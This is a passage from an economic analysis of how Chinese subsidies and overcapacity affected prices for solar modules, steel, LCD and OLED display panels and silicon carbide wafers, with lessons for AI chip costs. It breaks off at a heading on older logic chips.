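| January 2026 | $0.115 | +31% |
| May 2026 | $0.117 | +2% |
| August 2026 | $0.108 | −8% |

The campaign may not be the only cause of the January jump. Traders had been expecting China to reduce a tax rebate on solar exports. A smaller rebate raises exporters' costs, so they charge foreign buyers more even if they earn nothing extra.

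The higher prices did not last. By May smaller manufacturers were undercutting the leaders to win orders, pv magazine reported. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) reports that factories ran at 40 to 60% of capacity in July, and that by the end of that month the price of polysilicon had fallen more than 40% since the start of the year, to below the average cost of production.

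Regulators responded by tightening limits on energy use, which would push out inefficient plants, and by setting common accounting rules that make it easier to prove a firm is selling below cost. In August, eight leading polysilicon producers publicly promised not to sell any solar product below a cost benchmark (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*).

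Such promises are hard to keep because a factory that sells slightly below the agreed price wins orders from its rivals. Module prices rose to 10.8 cents in late August as polysilicon and other inputs became more expensive, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices rise on upstream cost pressure* (2026). But export prices stayed flat in October despite producers' attempt to set minimum prices, as *China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism* (2026) reported. They slipped in November as makers cleared stocks of less efficient modules before a stricter standard took effect, according to *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026).

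In August 2026, panels still cost about 23% more than in December 2025. Even if the campaign caused all of that increase, it reversed less than half of the price decline since November 2023, when prices were already at a record low.

### Who got the cheap panels

The world's installed solar capacity grew 173-fold between 2004 and 2019. Subsidies drove the early growth, but people now choose panels because they are the cheapest option, according to VoxChina's *Ray of Hope?*, a summary by the researchers behind the city study. China is the largest user, with about 1,270 gigawatts of capacity by June 2026, 15.8% more than a year earlier.

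Buyers outside China have benefited too. China exported modules worth 12.8 billion yuan in July 2026. The largest share, 18%, went to the Netherlands, whose ports serve much of Europe. Brazil overtook Australia to become the third-largest destination. These countries did not need competitive solar industries of their own to get cheap panels.

Low prices don't guarantee strong demand, however. Sales outside China were weak in the third quarter of 2026, according to SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026), and buyers decided what they would pay based partly on the returns they expected from their projects. A solar plant also needs land, labor, wiring and a grid connection, and cheaper modules don't reduce those costs.

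The United States is the main exception to cheap solar. Tariffs from Donald Trump's first term continued under Joe Biden and expired in February 2026, but other duties remained. According to S&P Global, American buyers paid 33.6 cents per watt for modules in November 2025, up from 24.6 cents in July. That was almost four times the export price of Chinese modules, about 9 cents, though the American price includes shipping and duties.

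The gap is likely to widen. In August 2026 Trump ordered minimum import prices for solar products and a 15% tariff, both in force since December 4. The minimum for modules is 38 cents per watt, and polysilicon, wafers and cells have their own minimums. The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives* (2026) presents the measures as a way to ensure a viable market for American producers. The American share of polysilicon production had dropped from 50% to 2%, according to S&P Global's *Trump unveils solar trade actions to boost US supply chain; industry split* (2026).

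An importer who pays less than the minimum of 38 cents per watt owes the difference as duty. A module invoiced at 25 cents therefore incurs a duty of 13 cents, plus the 15% tariff, according to Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026). If the importer can't document that the first independent American buyer paid at least the minimum, the duty is the full 38 cents. New American orders already cost 40 cents or more.

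A minimum price blocks more of the benefits of a foreign glut than an ordinary tariff. Under a 15% tariff, a Chinese price cut of 10 cents saves an American importer 11.5 cents. If the price is already below the minimum, the same cut raises the minimum-price duty by 10 cents, so the importer saves only 1.5 cents in ordinary tariff. If a government applied such a rule to AI chips, overcapacity abroad would do little for developers in that country.

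### Why solar prices stayed low

Some of the latest price decline is probably temporary. But even at the November 2023 price of 14 cents, a module would sell for 87% less than it cost to make in 2012, so most of the fall since 2012 does not depend on the current glut.

Solar met all five conditions for a lasting price collapse, though the American market was partly closed. Panels are a standard product. Demand grew very quickly, but by 2023 capacity had grown even faster. Most countries kept buying Chinese panels, so American tariffs did not leave the factories without customers. Foreign governments never cut off China's supply of polysilicon, and Chinese firms had time to fail many times before learning to make it themselves.

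Access to technology mattered most in the early years. A new company did not have to invent its own way to make solar cells, because equipment makers in Germany, the United States and elsewhere sold complete production lines and helped customers start them up. They advertised this openly. A 2010 presentation by the German equipment maker Centrotherm, which Kavlak and colleagues used as a source of cost data, was titled "PV Panels for the US: Make - not Buy!" A city government with cheap land and a willing state bank could therefore get factories running within a few years, and hundreds of firms could enter at once.

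New manufacturers cannot buy their way into AI processors as easily as into solar panels, because no supplier sells a complete factory for advanced chips along with the knowledge needed to run it.

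## Steel and overcapacity that does not clear

Anyone with enough money can buy a steel mill or a solar factory, but steelmaking improves far more slowly than solar manufacturing. Most steel starts in a blast furnace, which uses coal to turn iron ore into molten iron. An oxygen furnace then turns the iron into steel. The main alternative, an electric arc furnace, melts scrap. Both methods are many decades old, so steel is a good test of how a subsidized glut affects prices when production costs don't fall much.

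### The size of the surplus

The world's mills could make 2,445 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, according to *Steel Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026). They made 1,851 million tonnes, and customers used 1,805 million. Excess capacity, which the OECD measures as capacity minus demand, was 640 million tonnes, or about 35% of demand.

This figure overstates how much capacity would have to close, because no industry runs at full capacity. Mills used about 76% of theirs. If 80% is normal, which is a common rule of thumb, they could have made the same amount of steel with about 2,314 million tonnes of capacity. The surplus would then be about 130 million tonnes, still as much as the European Union and the United Kingdom together produced that year.

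Chinese exports grew much faster than world capacity:

| Year | World capacity (million tonnes) | Chinese exports (million tonnes) | China's share of world exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,414 | 65 | 18% |
| 2022 | 2,424 | 67 | 22% |
| 2023 | 2,427 | 93 | 28% |
| 2024 | 2,443 | 115 | 34% |
| 2025 | 2,445 | 131 | 41% |

China's own capacity fell by 1% over these years while its exports doubled. Exports rose mainly because Chinese construction slumped. In 2025 Chinese mills made 961 million tonnes of steel and Chinese customers used 831 million, 6.9% less than the year before. The 130-million-tonne difference is close to what China exported. A glut can evidently grow without new factories if demand falls and the old ones stay open.

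Capacity also jumped in 2026, reaching 2,533 million tonnes in the first half of the year. This was the largest increase since 2013, while demand fell 1.6% (Silva, 2026, *Global steel excess capacity could exceed 700 million tonnes*). The OECD's steel committee warns that the excess could pass 700 million tonnes by the end of the year. The OECD had not expected that much until about 2027 (*Surging excess capacity threatens steel market stability, employment and decarbonisation plans*, 2025). Its short-term forecasts can also be too high. In late 2025 it warned of an excess of more than 680 million tonnes for that year (SteelOrbis, *OECD warns global steel overcapacity could surpass 680 million mt in 2025*), 40 million more than its later estimate.

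Chinese steel exporters' revenue grew much less than their tonnage between 2019 and 2025 because the price per tonne fell. From January to October 2026, the average price rose 2.3% to $711 a tonne, while exports fell 2.3% to 95.5 million tonnes, according to Eastmoney's *中钢协：10月我国出口钢材985.4万吨 环比下降6.1%* (2026). These figures come from China's steel association, whose export totals are lower than the OECD's. China has required export licenses for all steel mill products since January 2026, which may have held back some shipments.

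### The closures of 2016 to 2018

China has tried to close surplus mills before. In February 2016, a few months after steel prices hit a record low, the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to remove 100 to 150 million tonnes of capacity within five years. The labor minister expected 500,000 steelworkers to lose their jobs, and the central government set aside 100 billion yuan to help them and laid-off coal miners. By the end of 2018, officials said they had reached the upper end of the target, two years early. In 2017 the government also shut down induction furnaces that melted scrap into substandard steel, often illegally. These furnaces had a capacity of about 140 million tonnes, much of it missing from official statistics.

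Steel prices recovered. Rebar, the ribbed bar that reinforces concrete, more than doubled in price in China between late 2015 and late 2017. The closures caused only part of the increase, since the government was also stimulating construction, and iron ore and coking coal had become more expensive. By 2020 Chinese steel exports were less than half their 2015 level.

But Chinese steel output grew from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to more than a billion in 2020. Some of this growth only replaced the uncounted output of the illegal furnaces. The rest came from surviving mills, which had become profitable again and so had reason to expand.

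In 2021 the government adopted rules that generally required steelmakers to close more capacity than they built. Steelmakers can obey such rules and still increase their usable capacity. Suppose a company scraps 3 million tonnes of capacity that has been idle for years, then builds 2 million tonnes of new capacity. Official capacity falls by 1 million tonnes, but the company can now make 2 million tonnes more than before. The OECD reports that some of the closed plants had been running at low levels or not at all. The government suspended the scheme in 2024.

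Draft rules from October 2025 would let steelmakers count a plant's closure toward new capacity only if they prove the plant had been operating. They would also have to retire 1.5 tonnes of capacity for every new tonne at blast-furnace mills. Chinese companies plan to add up to 38.6 million tonnes of capacity by 2028, and it is unclear how much they will close in exchange.

### Why surplus mills stay open

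A blast furnace has to run continuously between major repairs and takes decades to pay for itself, so its owner has even less reason than most manufacturers to stop producing when the price drops below full cost. Steel gluts were a problem long before China dominated the industry. In the 1970s, companies around the world built mills based on optimistic forecasts, and the first oil shock hit just as they were starting up the new furnaces.

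State ownership weakens the pressure to close steel mills. Baowu, the world's largest steelmaker, belongs to China's central government, and provincial governments own several of its big rivals. Chinese firms are also involved in more than half of the capacity that steelmakers plan to build outside their home countries, and state-owned companies take part in 70% of these Chinese investments. New mills in Southeast Asia can therefore replace capacity that closes in China.

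Some local subsidies reward production directly. Yunhe County in Zhejiang province pays steelmakers up to 2.3% of their annual sales, plus a bonus for each tonne above an agreed baseline. On a tonne that sells for 3,500 yuan, the sales grant is worth up to 80 yuan, so the mill can keep running at a price that much lower than it could without the grant. These payments work against Beijing's campaign to stop price wars.

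Cheap loans also help steel mills stay open. By early 2025, banks in Hebei, China's largest steel-producing province, had lent 15.8 billion yuan to 11 steelmakers and one of their customers under a program for cleaner production, at interest rates 0.05 to 1.5 percentage points below those on comparable loans. Even at the largest discount, the borrowers together save only about 240 million yuan ($33 million) a year, which is little for companies of this size. The new equipment probably matters more, because it extends the life of mills that might otherwise have closed, and the program does not require borrowers to cut capacity.

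The OECD estimates that in 2024 the typical Chinese steelmaker received 15 times as much support, relative to its assets, as the typical steelmaker elsewhere. This ratio includes cheap loans, so Zhu and Guo's objection to how the OECD measures them applies here too. The OECD also found that the more subsidy a steelmaker receives, the less its gains in market share depend on profitability or efficiency. This is only a correlation, and governments may give the most help to companies that are already weak, but in either case the weak companies are not shrinking.

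Some of the closures happened in other countries instead. Between 2021 and 2025, the United Kingdom lost 40% of its steelmaking capacity and Japan lost 7%. India added 41 million tonnes, more than the net increase for the whole world. Its new mills mostly serve a growing home market, but the government wants 300 million tonnes of capacity by 2030–31. The OECD projects that this would exceed Indian demand by about 90 million tonnes.

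### A cheap market and a dear one

Many importing countries have responded with trade barriers that cover most kinds of steel:

| Importer | Main barrier in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | 50% tariff on the full value of goods made almost entirely of steel, and 25% on goods made substantially of it |
| European Union | 50% duty on imports above a quota, with quotas about 47% smaller than in 2024; agreed in April to apply from July 1 |
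| United Kingdom | 50% duty above a quota, with quotas 60% smaller than before; announced in March to follow rules that expired on June 30 |
| Canada | 50% duty above a quota, which for countries without a trade agreement is 20% of their 2024 shipments |
| Mexico | 35% tariff on most steel from countries without a trade agreement |

A quota can block a foreign price cut more completely than an ordinary tariff does. Once importers have used up the European quota, each further tonne costs them an extra 50%, and they will buy it only if it is still cheaper than European steel. A small price cut in China may therefore have no effect in Europe.

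These barriers have split the world market. In January 2026, rebar and hot-rolled coil (the sheet steel used in cars and appliances) cost more than twice as much in the United States as in China, and 50% more in the European Union than in China. Futures prices at the time suggested traders expected the gaps to last.

The American tariff alone cannot explain a gap this large. If coil costs $100 in China, a 50% tariff raises it to $150 before shipping, still well below the American price of $200. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from antidumping duties, which countries charge on goods that exporters sell below their normal price, and countervailing duties, which offset subsidies. In 2025, governments had 395 such measures against steel in place or under investigation, 113 of them aimed at China. European coil faces fewer of these duties, but if it costs $150 in Europe, the American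 tariff raises it to $225. American mills can therefore charge $200 without losing many customers to European mills.

A gap of this size also gives traders a strong incentive to get around the barriers. The OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying* describes one method, in which traders send plain sheet steel to a third country, coat it with zinc there and ship it on as a different product. The OECD examined more than 260 cases in which its members had opened antidumping or countervailing investigations against Chinese steel products in 2023 and 2024. In 88 of them, China then exported more of the same product to Southeast Asia, and in 51 of those, Southeast Asia exported more of it to OECD countries. These patterns raise suspicion of evasion but do not prove it in any single case. Several governments now want importers to state where the steel was melted.

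American mills have done well behind the barriers. Silva reports that they produced 8.4% more in October 2026 than a year earlier. Their customers, including the builders of data centers, pay for this through higher prices. The OECD says data center builders' purchases help support American steel demand.

Buyers still get cheap steel in countries that keep their markets open, but fewer countries now do. Southeast Asian countries, which absorbed much of China's surplus, began 35 antidumping investigations between 2020 and 2024. A US-led group of steel-producing economies has agreed to coordinate action against firms that dodge tariffs, according to IANS's *US-led steel forum targets global overcapacity* (2026). Coordinated action may also spread to other industries. In USTR's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Addressing Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026), 15 trade ministers promised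 to explore joint measures in five more sectors, including solar panels and "foundational" semiconductors (older chip types).

### Prices without progress

Comparing prices in two gluts is the fairest way to check whether steel has become cheaper to make, because producers' margins were thin in both. Chinese steel exports averaged about $560 a tonne in 2015, according to customs data, and about $695 in the first ten months of 2025, based on the steel association's figures. That is a 24% increase, but American consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the decade, so steel became perhaps a tenth cheaper after inflation. By contrast, Chinese solar modules sold for 8.4 cents per watt in February 2025, 92% less than a typical module had cost to make in 2012. The steel comparison is rough because China's mix of exports has changed, but no plausible correction would bring steel's decline close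 to solar's.

Steelmakers have less room to cut costs than solar manufacturers because they spend so much on raw materials and energy. Solar manufacturers learned to use less silicon per watt, but a tonne of steel still needs almost a tonne of iron. In 2025 the price of a typical basket of steelmaking materials rose 10% while Chinese steel prices stayed flat. Higher material prices raise a mill's cash cost, which raises the floor for steel prices in a glut.

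Slow growth also limits learning. The world's solar capacity doubled more than seven times between 2004 and 2019, while the OECD expects steel demand to grow by only 0.9% a year until 2030. An industry with flat output that has already produced thirty years' worth of goods would need another thirty years to double its cumulative output. Even with solar's learning rate, a 20% fall in costs per doubling, its costs would fall by less than 1% a year.

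Steel prices have risen and fallen with demand, closures and the cost of raw materials. Subsidies have changed who makes steel more than they have lowered the cost of making it.

A chip factory could end up in a similar position if it cannot move to a better process, for example because foreign governments block the sale of newer machines. The factory in the earlier example has a full cost of $2,500 per wafer and a cash cost of $1,500. If its chips initially sell at full cost, a glut can lower their price by about 40%, but only once.

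Suppose rivals start at the same price for a given amount of computing and cut it by 20% a year through better processes. They charge 64% of the original price after two years and 51% after three. Sometime in the third year, they undercut the stalled factory even if it sells at cash cost. Better chip designs could delay this, and the factory might keep customers who have no access to the rivals' chips. Those customers would get one large price cut but could lose part of it whenever demand caught up with capacity.

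## Display panels and the exit of Korean and Japanese makers

Display panels are a closer precedent for chips than solar panels or steel. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?* (2024) reports that a new display plant can cost $7 billion and take three to four years to build, that much of the work happens in a clean room, and that the manufacturing process is close to 70% similar to chipmaking. Chinese panel makers also grew with equity investment from the state, as many of the country's chip firms are doing now. Most of their foreign competitors have since left the business, so buyers already know what the Chinese makers charge with fewer rivals.

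### Why larger glass is cheaper

A liquid-crystal display (LCD) has two glass sheets with liquid crystal between them. On one sheet, the factory deposits and patterns thin layers to form millions of transistors, one for each dot of color in the picture. The other sheet carries red, green and blue filters. The factory adds the liquid crystal, glues the sheets together and cuts them into panels. In a television, a backlight shines through the panel, and the transistors control how much light passes at each dot. The sheets must line up to within a few microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. Advanced chips need alignment roughly a thousand times finer, which is one reason money helps a newcomer more in displays than in chips.

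Panel makers number their plants by generation, and each new generation handles larger sheets of glass. A sheet that yields more panels lowers the machine cost per panel, according to the Beijing panel maker BOE's *2021 年非公开发行 A 股股票预案（修订稿）* (2021). This matters because depreciation, the yearly charge for the aging of buildings and machines, can make up 30 to 40% of the cost of an LCD panel. BOE's depreciation was about 38 billion yuan in 2024, according to its *投资者关系活动记录表* (2025).

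BOE's plant in Wuhan uses generation 10.5 glass, the largest size in the industry when BOE planned the plant. According to Display Daily's *BOE Formalises Second G10.5 Plan*, the plant cost about 46 billion yuan ($7 billion) and can process 120,000 sheets a month, enough for just under a million 65-inch television panels. At eight panels per sheet, that is about 11.5 million panels a year. Spread over ten years and excluding interest, construction adds about $61 to the cost of each panel. If an equally expensive plant cut only four panels from each sheet, construction would add $122 per panel.

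### Who paid for the Wuhan plant

BOE has worked with local governments since at least 2008, when it agreed with the city of Hefei to build a sixth-generation plant, according to Marbridge Consulting's *BOE to Build 6G TFT-LCD Production Line in Hefei* (2008). A year later, a Hefei development zone promised it a 260 million yuan grant for product development. Information Display's *China Continues to Expand Display Operations* reports that local governments competed for plants to revive their economies during the downturn. In Yang's *BOE Launches Fourth Plant for Cutting-Edge Displays* (2018), an executive at another Chinese manufacturer suggested that BOE had spread its factories across the country to collect local subsidies, and thought that fewer locations would bring better economies of scale.

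The Wuhan plant's financing, which Yang's *Display-Maker BOE Unveils New Plants in Chongqing, Wuhan* (2018) describes, looked like this:

| Source of money | Billion yuan | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| BOE (shares) | 6 | 13% |
| City and provincial investors (shares) | 20 | 43% |
| Loans and other funds | 20 | 43% |

BOE put up 13% of the money but controlled the plant, because Wuhan's investment company agreed in December 2018 to vote its shares as BOE wished. By the end of 2020, the plant had also borrowed 15.2 billion yuan from a group of banks.

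In 2021 BOE started to buy out the local investors. It raised 20.3 billion yuan by selling new shares (BOE, 2021) and set aside 6.5 billion of this for about 24% of the Wuhan plant. A Beijing state fund had agreed to buy 4 billion yuan of the new shares, so money from Beijing helped repay the investors in Wuhan. The sellers had paid 6.26 billion yuan for their stake, so they gained about 4% in total, before interest on their own borrowing. A private investor who had backed an unfinished factory would have wanted far more. If the local investors had demanded 10% a year on their 20 billion yuan, the plant would have needed another 2 billion yuan a year, or about $26 for every 65-inch panel.

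Other cities were more generous. In Fuzhou, a city company lent BOE 10.9 billion yuan at zero interest. Compared with a loan at a market rate of 5%, this would have saved BOE almost 550 million yuan a year. The city then forgave 6.3 billion yuan of the debt. In Hefei, BOE at first owned only 8.33% of its 10.5-generation plant, with a city fund owning the rest. The plant lost 2.7 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2022, according to Wang's *China's BOE to Spend Almost USD1 Billion to Hike Stake in Hefei* (2022), so most of that loss fell on the city. BOE bought another 28.3% that December for 6.9 billion yuan, about 5% less than it had offered in July.

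BOE's main Chinese rivals in television panels are HKC and TCL CSOT, part of the electronics group TCL. BOE and TCL together received more than 12 billion yuan in government support between 2011 and 2016, according to Caixin Global's *BOE Technology to Build $7 Billion LCD Plant in Wuhan* (2017). HKC listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange only in June 2026, raising 7.4 billion yuan.

Pamir Consulting estimates that the Chinese government subsidizes 50 to 70% of display makers' investment costs (Nellis, Reuters). This is probably too high, because it counts state share purchases as well as grants and discounts. Investors can recover what they spend on shares, as the Wuhan investors did with the shares they sold.

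### The crystal cycle

Panel makers have long gone through booms and busts, which the industry calls the crystal cycle, partly because each new plant adds a lot of capacity at once. Prices fell by up to 30% in the glut of 2008, according to SHINE. Prices were rising again when BOE announced its Wuhan plant in 2017, but experts warned that the many new Chinese plants could cause another glut. There was another glut by 2019, when the Wuhan plant started mass production.

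Prices then rose sharply from 2020 until mid-2021 and fell for fifteen months. The table gives panel prices for two common television sizes. The prices come from different research firms, so small differences mean little. The August 2022 figures were calculated from a price range per square metre in Display Daily's *LCD TV Panel Prices Headed for One "L" of a Recovery*.

| Date | 55-inch panel | 65-inch panel |
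|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $135 | – |
| February 2022 | $109 | $179 |
| June 2022 | about $90 | – |
| August 2022 | $83–92 | $115–128 |
| November 2026 | $123 | $173 |

In June 2022, the price of a 55-inch panel was the lowest since the newspaper Nikkei began its survey in 2006, according to Gizchina's *LCD panels for smart TVs price is falling due to low demand*. By August, panels smaller than 75 inches sold for less than most suppliers' cash cost. Subsidized capacity was only part of the reason, since consumers were also buying fewer televisions and warehouses were full. Samsung, the largest television maker, halted its panel purchases in June. The research firm Omdia (2022) expected panel makers to use 73% of their capacity that summer, the lowest share since 2012.

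### Who left, and when

Japanese companies retreated first. By 2010 they had stopped investing in LCD plants beyond the eighth generation. Sharp closed its tenth-generation plant in the third quarter of 2024, according to Counterpoint Research (2025). Japan Display closed its LCD plant in Tottori in the second quarter of 2025 and was due to close its Mobara plant a year later.

Samsung Display left the LCD business in 2022. LG Display stopped making LCD television panels in Korea at the end of that year and gave up its last plant for them, in Guangzhou, in April 2025, according to Kwon's *中 패널값 줄줄이 인상…삼성·LG, 연말 TV 마진 부담 커진다* (2026). China Daily reported that TCL CSOT paid about 11.1 billion yuan for the Guangzhou business.

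ITIF's figures for LCD market share show the scale of the change. Rounding or differences between sources may explain why the second column adds up to slightly more than 100%:

| Producer | 2004 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0% | 72% |
| Taiwan | 38% | 22% |
| South Korea | 36% | 4% |
| Japan | 22% | 4% |

China had 68% of the world's capacity for all kinds of display in 2023, and Counterpoint expects 75% by 2028.

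ITIF blames Chinese subsidies for driving foreign competitors out. The subsidies clearly made it harder to earn a normal return on a new plant, but the Korean firms also had a more profitable technology to move to. According to Display Daily's *LCD TV Panel Prices in Free-Fall in September*, they had already decided to leave by September 2021, which was a year before prices reached their lowest point. The price crash may have sped up their exit, but it did not change their plans.

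The exits removed less capacity than the list of departing companies suggests. LG Display's Guangzhou plant kept running under its new owner, and HKC bought a used production line from Japan Display, according to UBI Research.

### The retreat to OLED

Samsung Display and LG Display now concentrate on organic light-emitting diode (OLED) panels, whose pixels emit their own light. These panels can be thinner than LCDs and can bend, but cost more. OLED is still a small part of the television market. Samsung Electronics, Samsung Display's parent, expects to ship 2.31 million OLED televisions in 2026 and to buy 35.8 million LCD panels, according to Nam's *TV businesses of Samsung, LG face mounting pressure* (2026).

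Chinese firms have followed the Koreans into smaller OLED panels, such as those in phones. ITIF reports that their share of that market rose from 36.6% in 2023 to 50.5% in the first quarter of 2024. But Samsung Display still led the smartphone display market in the third quarter of 2025 with more than 51%, according to TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026), which appears to measure share by revenue. Both figures could be right if Chinese firms sell many cheaper panels while Samsung supplies the most expensive phones.

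ITIF quotes Willy Shih, a Harvard professor, who compares an estimated Korean production cost of $62 for a 6.7-inch OLED phone panel with Chinese prices of $20 to $23. Shih says only a firm that ignores capital costs could charge so little. But materials alone account for $28 of the Korean cost, so Chinese firms must also have cheaper materials, sell simpler panels or lose money on every unit.

The Chinese panel maker Visionox lost 1.6 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025 while building a $7.5 billion OLED plant. Hefei's investment arm responded by investing $412 million, which raised its stake from 11.5% to 31.9%, according to OLED-Info's *The goverment of Hefei invests $412 million in Visionox*.

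BOE is in a stronger position. Xinhua (2026) reported that its latest OLED plant, in Chengdu, cost 63 billion yuan and began mass production in June 2026. BOE planned to contribute nearly 20 billion yuan, and two state-owned investors about 9 billion each, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Display Panel Giant BOE Joins Hands With SOEs*. BOE's share of the cost was therefore about 32%, compared with 13% in Wuhan. Samsung Display has been preparing a plant of the same generation, so the Korean makers' retreat to OLED has only delayed their competition with subsidized rivals.

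### Fewer sellers, less output

With few competitors left, panel makers can raise prices by producing less. In November 2026 a 65-inch panel sold for $173, and Omdia put its cash cost for the year at about $117, which leaves a margin of about $56. If every maker cut output by 10%, the price would have to rise by only about $6, or 3.6%, for them to earn as much as before, and any larger rise would increase their profit. But if a firm with a tenth of the market made the same cut alone, it would reduce world supply by only 1%. The price would hardly move, and its rivals would get most of the benefit.

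In late 2023 Omdia forecast that Chinese firms would run their LCD plants at 60 to 70% of capacity, and perhaps below 60% in early 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Shaking LCD Panels in China... Korean Companies Breaking a Sweat*. The same firms were reportedly pressing Samsung and Sony to accept higher prices.

BOE, TCL CSOT and HKC cut output again in early 2026. According to TrendForce's *Lunar New Year Production Cuts in China to Tighten LCD TV Panel* (2026), they planned to stop their assembly plants for five to ten days around the Lunar New Year and slow their main factories, which would lower utilization by 3.5 percentage points to 87.7%. Prices had reached a recent low in December 2025 and rose in the first quarter. Counterpoint Research attributes the increase to controlled supply, since demand was stagnant. Display Daily describes the three firms as orchestrating the pause, but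 each might have paused anyway, since a holiday shutdown also saves labor costs.

This discipline has limits. Television makers stocked up before the football World Cup, and demand weakened afterwards. Panel makers still kept their largest plants busy, and prices fell in July and August (Kuo, *High production keeps TV panel prices falling in August*, 2026). TCL CSOT, HKC and BOE then each told customers they would raise prices from September or the fourth quarter, citing the cost of parts and materials. Prices stayed flat in October and November, but Omdia expects them to rise in December.

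Samsung and LG have few alternatives to Chinese panel suppliers. LG Electronics will buy about 94% of its LCD panels from Chinese suppliers this year. Neither company can easily charge consumers more, because they compete with Chinese television brands, including TCL, whose own group makes panels. Samsung's television and appliance business lost 200 billion won in the third quarter of 2026. Chen's *China's LCD cuts and price hikes threaten Samsung TV profits* (2026) warns of prolonged losses as Samsung's dependence on China grows.

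### How far prices have recovered

In November 2026, a 55-inch panel sold for about 37% more than in June 2022, but 9% less than in November 2021. Some of the recovery reflects higher production costs. Omdia (2026) expects a 65-inch panel to cost 6.5% more to make in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, partly because AI servers are using up the supply of printed circuit boards.

Most of the recovery is in margins. In August 2022 a typical 65-inch panel sold for less than its cash cost, and it now sells for $56 more than that cost. This is close to the $61 per panel that the Wuhan plant needs to recover its construction cost, before interest. Prices have returned to roughly what an unsubsidized factory would need to break even, and Chinese makers are not yet charging monopoly prices. That may be hard while Taiwan still has almost a fifth of world capacity. Counterpoint Research also finds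 that the industry is still in oversupply, but expects capacity to grow by only 1.9% a year until 2030, slowly enough for demand to catch up.

Subsidies can thus lead to a concentrated industry that no longer sells at low prices. Television makers could buy panels below cash cost for only part of 2022, and they now depend on a few suppliers that can cut output together. Solar and steel still have too many producers to have reached this stage, although Beijing's campaign against price wars is pushing solar toward it. If subsidized chipmakers followed the same path as display makers, AI developers would get the lowest prices while many sellers were still competing for orders, and could lose those prices once the weaker sellers had left the market.

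## Subsidized silicon carbide, older logic chips and memory

Subsidized Chinese factories have already entered three parts of the chip industry, and prices moved differently in each. The price of silicon carbide wafers fell by more than half, while foundries cut their prices for older logic chips by less. Memory became so expensive that China's largest memory maker kept 85% of its revenue after production costs. Since the state supported all three industries, subsidies alone cannot explain the difference.

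### The silicon carbide price war

Silicon carbide (SiC) withstands higher voltages and temperatures than ordinary silicon and wastes less energy when a device switches on and off. Carmakers use SiC chips to control the motors of electric cars. Wafer makers grow the crystal in a furnace and slice it into wafers, and chipmakers build power chips on them.

The American company Wolfspeed led the market for silicon carbide wafers until Chinese firms undercut it. In early 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Global tech industry braces for “China shock” in mature chips* quoted a sales director at a German equipment maker, who said that a 6-inch Wolfspeed wafer had cost $1,500 two years earlier and that Chinese suppliers now charged $500 or less. Other executives said that Guangzhou Summit Crystal charged $500 and that TankeBlue, which supplies the German chipmaker Infineon, charged about $800. These figures compare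 Wolfspeed's old price with its rivals' new ones, so part of the gap may reflect quality. But Huxiu's *碳化硅产业全球震荡* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, reports a similar fall, from 5,000 yuan (about $700) to less than 2,000 yuan.

Newcomers could enter easily because American export controls do not cover most of the equipment. Chinese suppliers also cut the price of a crystal furnace from 3 million yuan to less than 1.5 million. Some wafer makers bought 8-inch machines before they could make acceptable 8-inch wafers. Defects tend to collect near the edge, so these firms cut the wafers down to 6 inches and sold the better center. This wastes 44% of the area, which makes sense only for a company that cares more about winning customers than about its return on the machine.

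In early 2023 Tesla said its next drive system would use 75% less SiC, and sales to electric carmakers fell short of what wafer makers had planned for (Chen, 2026, *SiC substrate capacity expansion continued*). Huxiu puts the designed capacity of Chinese 6-inch plants in 2024 at more than 13 million wafers a year and world demand at 1.5 million. It gives no source for either figure, and designed capacity probably includes lines that never ran. Even a quarter of that capacity would have been about twice world demand.

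Reports from 2026 conflict on whether the price war is over. In June, Huang's *How China's subsidized SiC boom is driving global prices to the floor* (2026) described Chinese producers still cutting prices on very thin margins. A month later, Huang's *Six-inch SiC substrate price rebounds as supply tightens* (2026) cited distributors who said 6-inch wafers were scarce and buyers had to pay more. Chen wrote in September that the decline had lasted through 2026 and expected the rebound in 2027. Distributors may have noticed the turn first, since prices for a few urgent orders can rise while the average price is still falling.

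The industry is moving to 8-inch wafers, which have 78% more area than 6-inch wafers. Leading Chinese suppliers are choosing their customers more carefully and trying to hold prices, according to Huang's *China's 8-inch SiC suppliers turn to pricing discipline after 6-inch price war* (2026). Holding prices will be difficult if they build all the capacity they have planned. Huxiu counts more than 4 million 8-inch wafers a year in planned capacity, against world demand of 150,000 in 2024.

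Demand is growing, though. SiC chips were in 31% of the main drive modules of new electric and hybrid cars in China in the first five months of 2026, according to TMTPost's *英飞凌续约Wolfspeed*. Data center operators also want them, because AI servers draw so much power that losses in the power supply have become expensive. Power supplies are the only direct connection between the SiC glut and AI. Cheaper SiC wafers can slightly lower the cost of powering a processor, but the processor itself can't be made from them.

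### Wolfspeed's bankruptcy

By February 2025, Wolfspeed's shares had lost more than 96% of their 2021 value. In June it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. It emerged three months later with 70% less debt.

Nikkei Asia presents Wolfspeed as a casualty of subsidized Chinese competition, while Huxiu blames the company's own overly aggressive expansion. The explanations are compatible, because Wolfspeed had borrowed heavily to build plants that could pay for themselves only at close to the old price, and Chinese firms with more patient investors then drove the price down. Japan's Rohm did not go bankrupt, but it too reported a series of quarterly losses from mid-2024.

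Wolfspeed's bankruptcy wiped out debt but left its factories in place. Infineon renewed its supply agreement with the company in October 2026. But the Chinese wafer maker SICC had overtaken Wolfspeed by then, according to *China's SiC race shifts from EVs to AI data centers* (Li, 2026).

### The dispute over older logic chips

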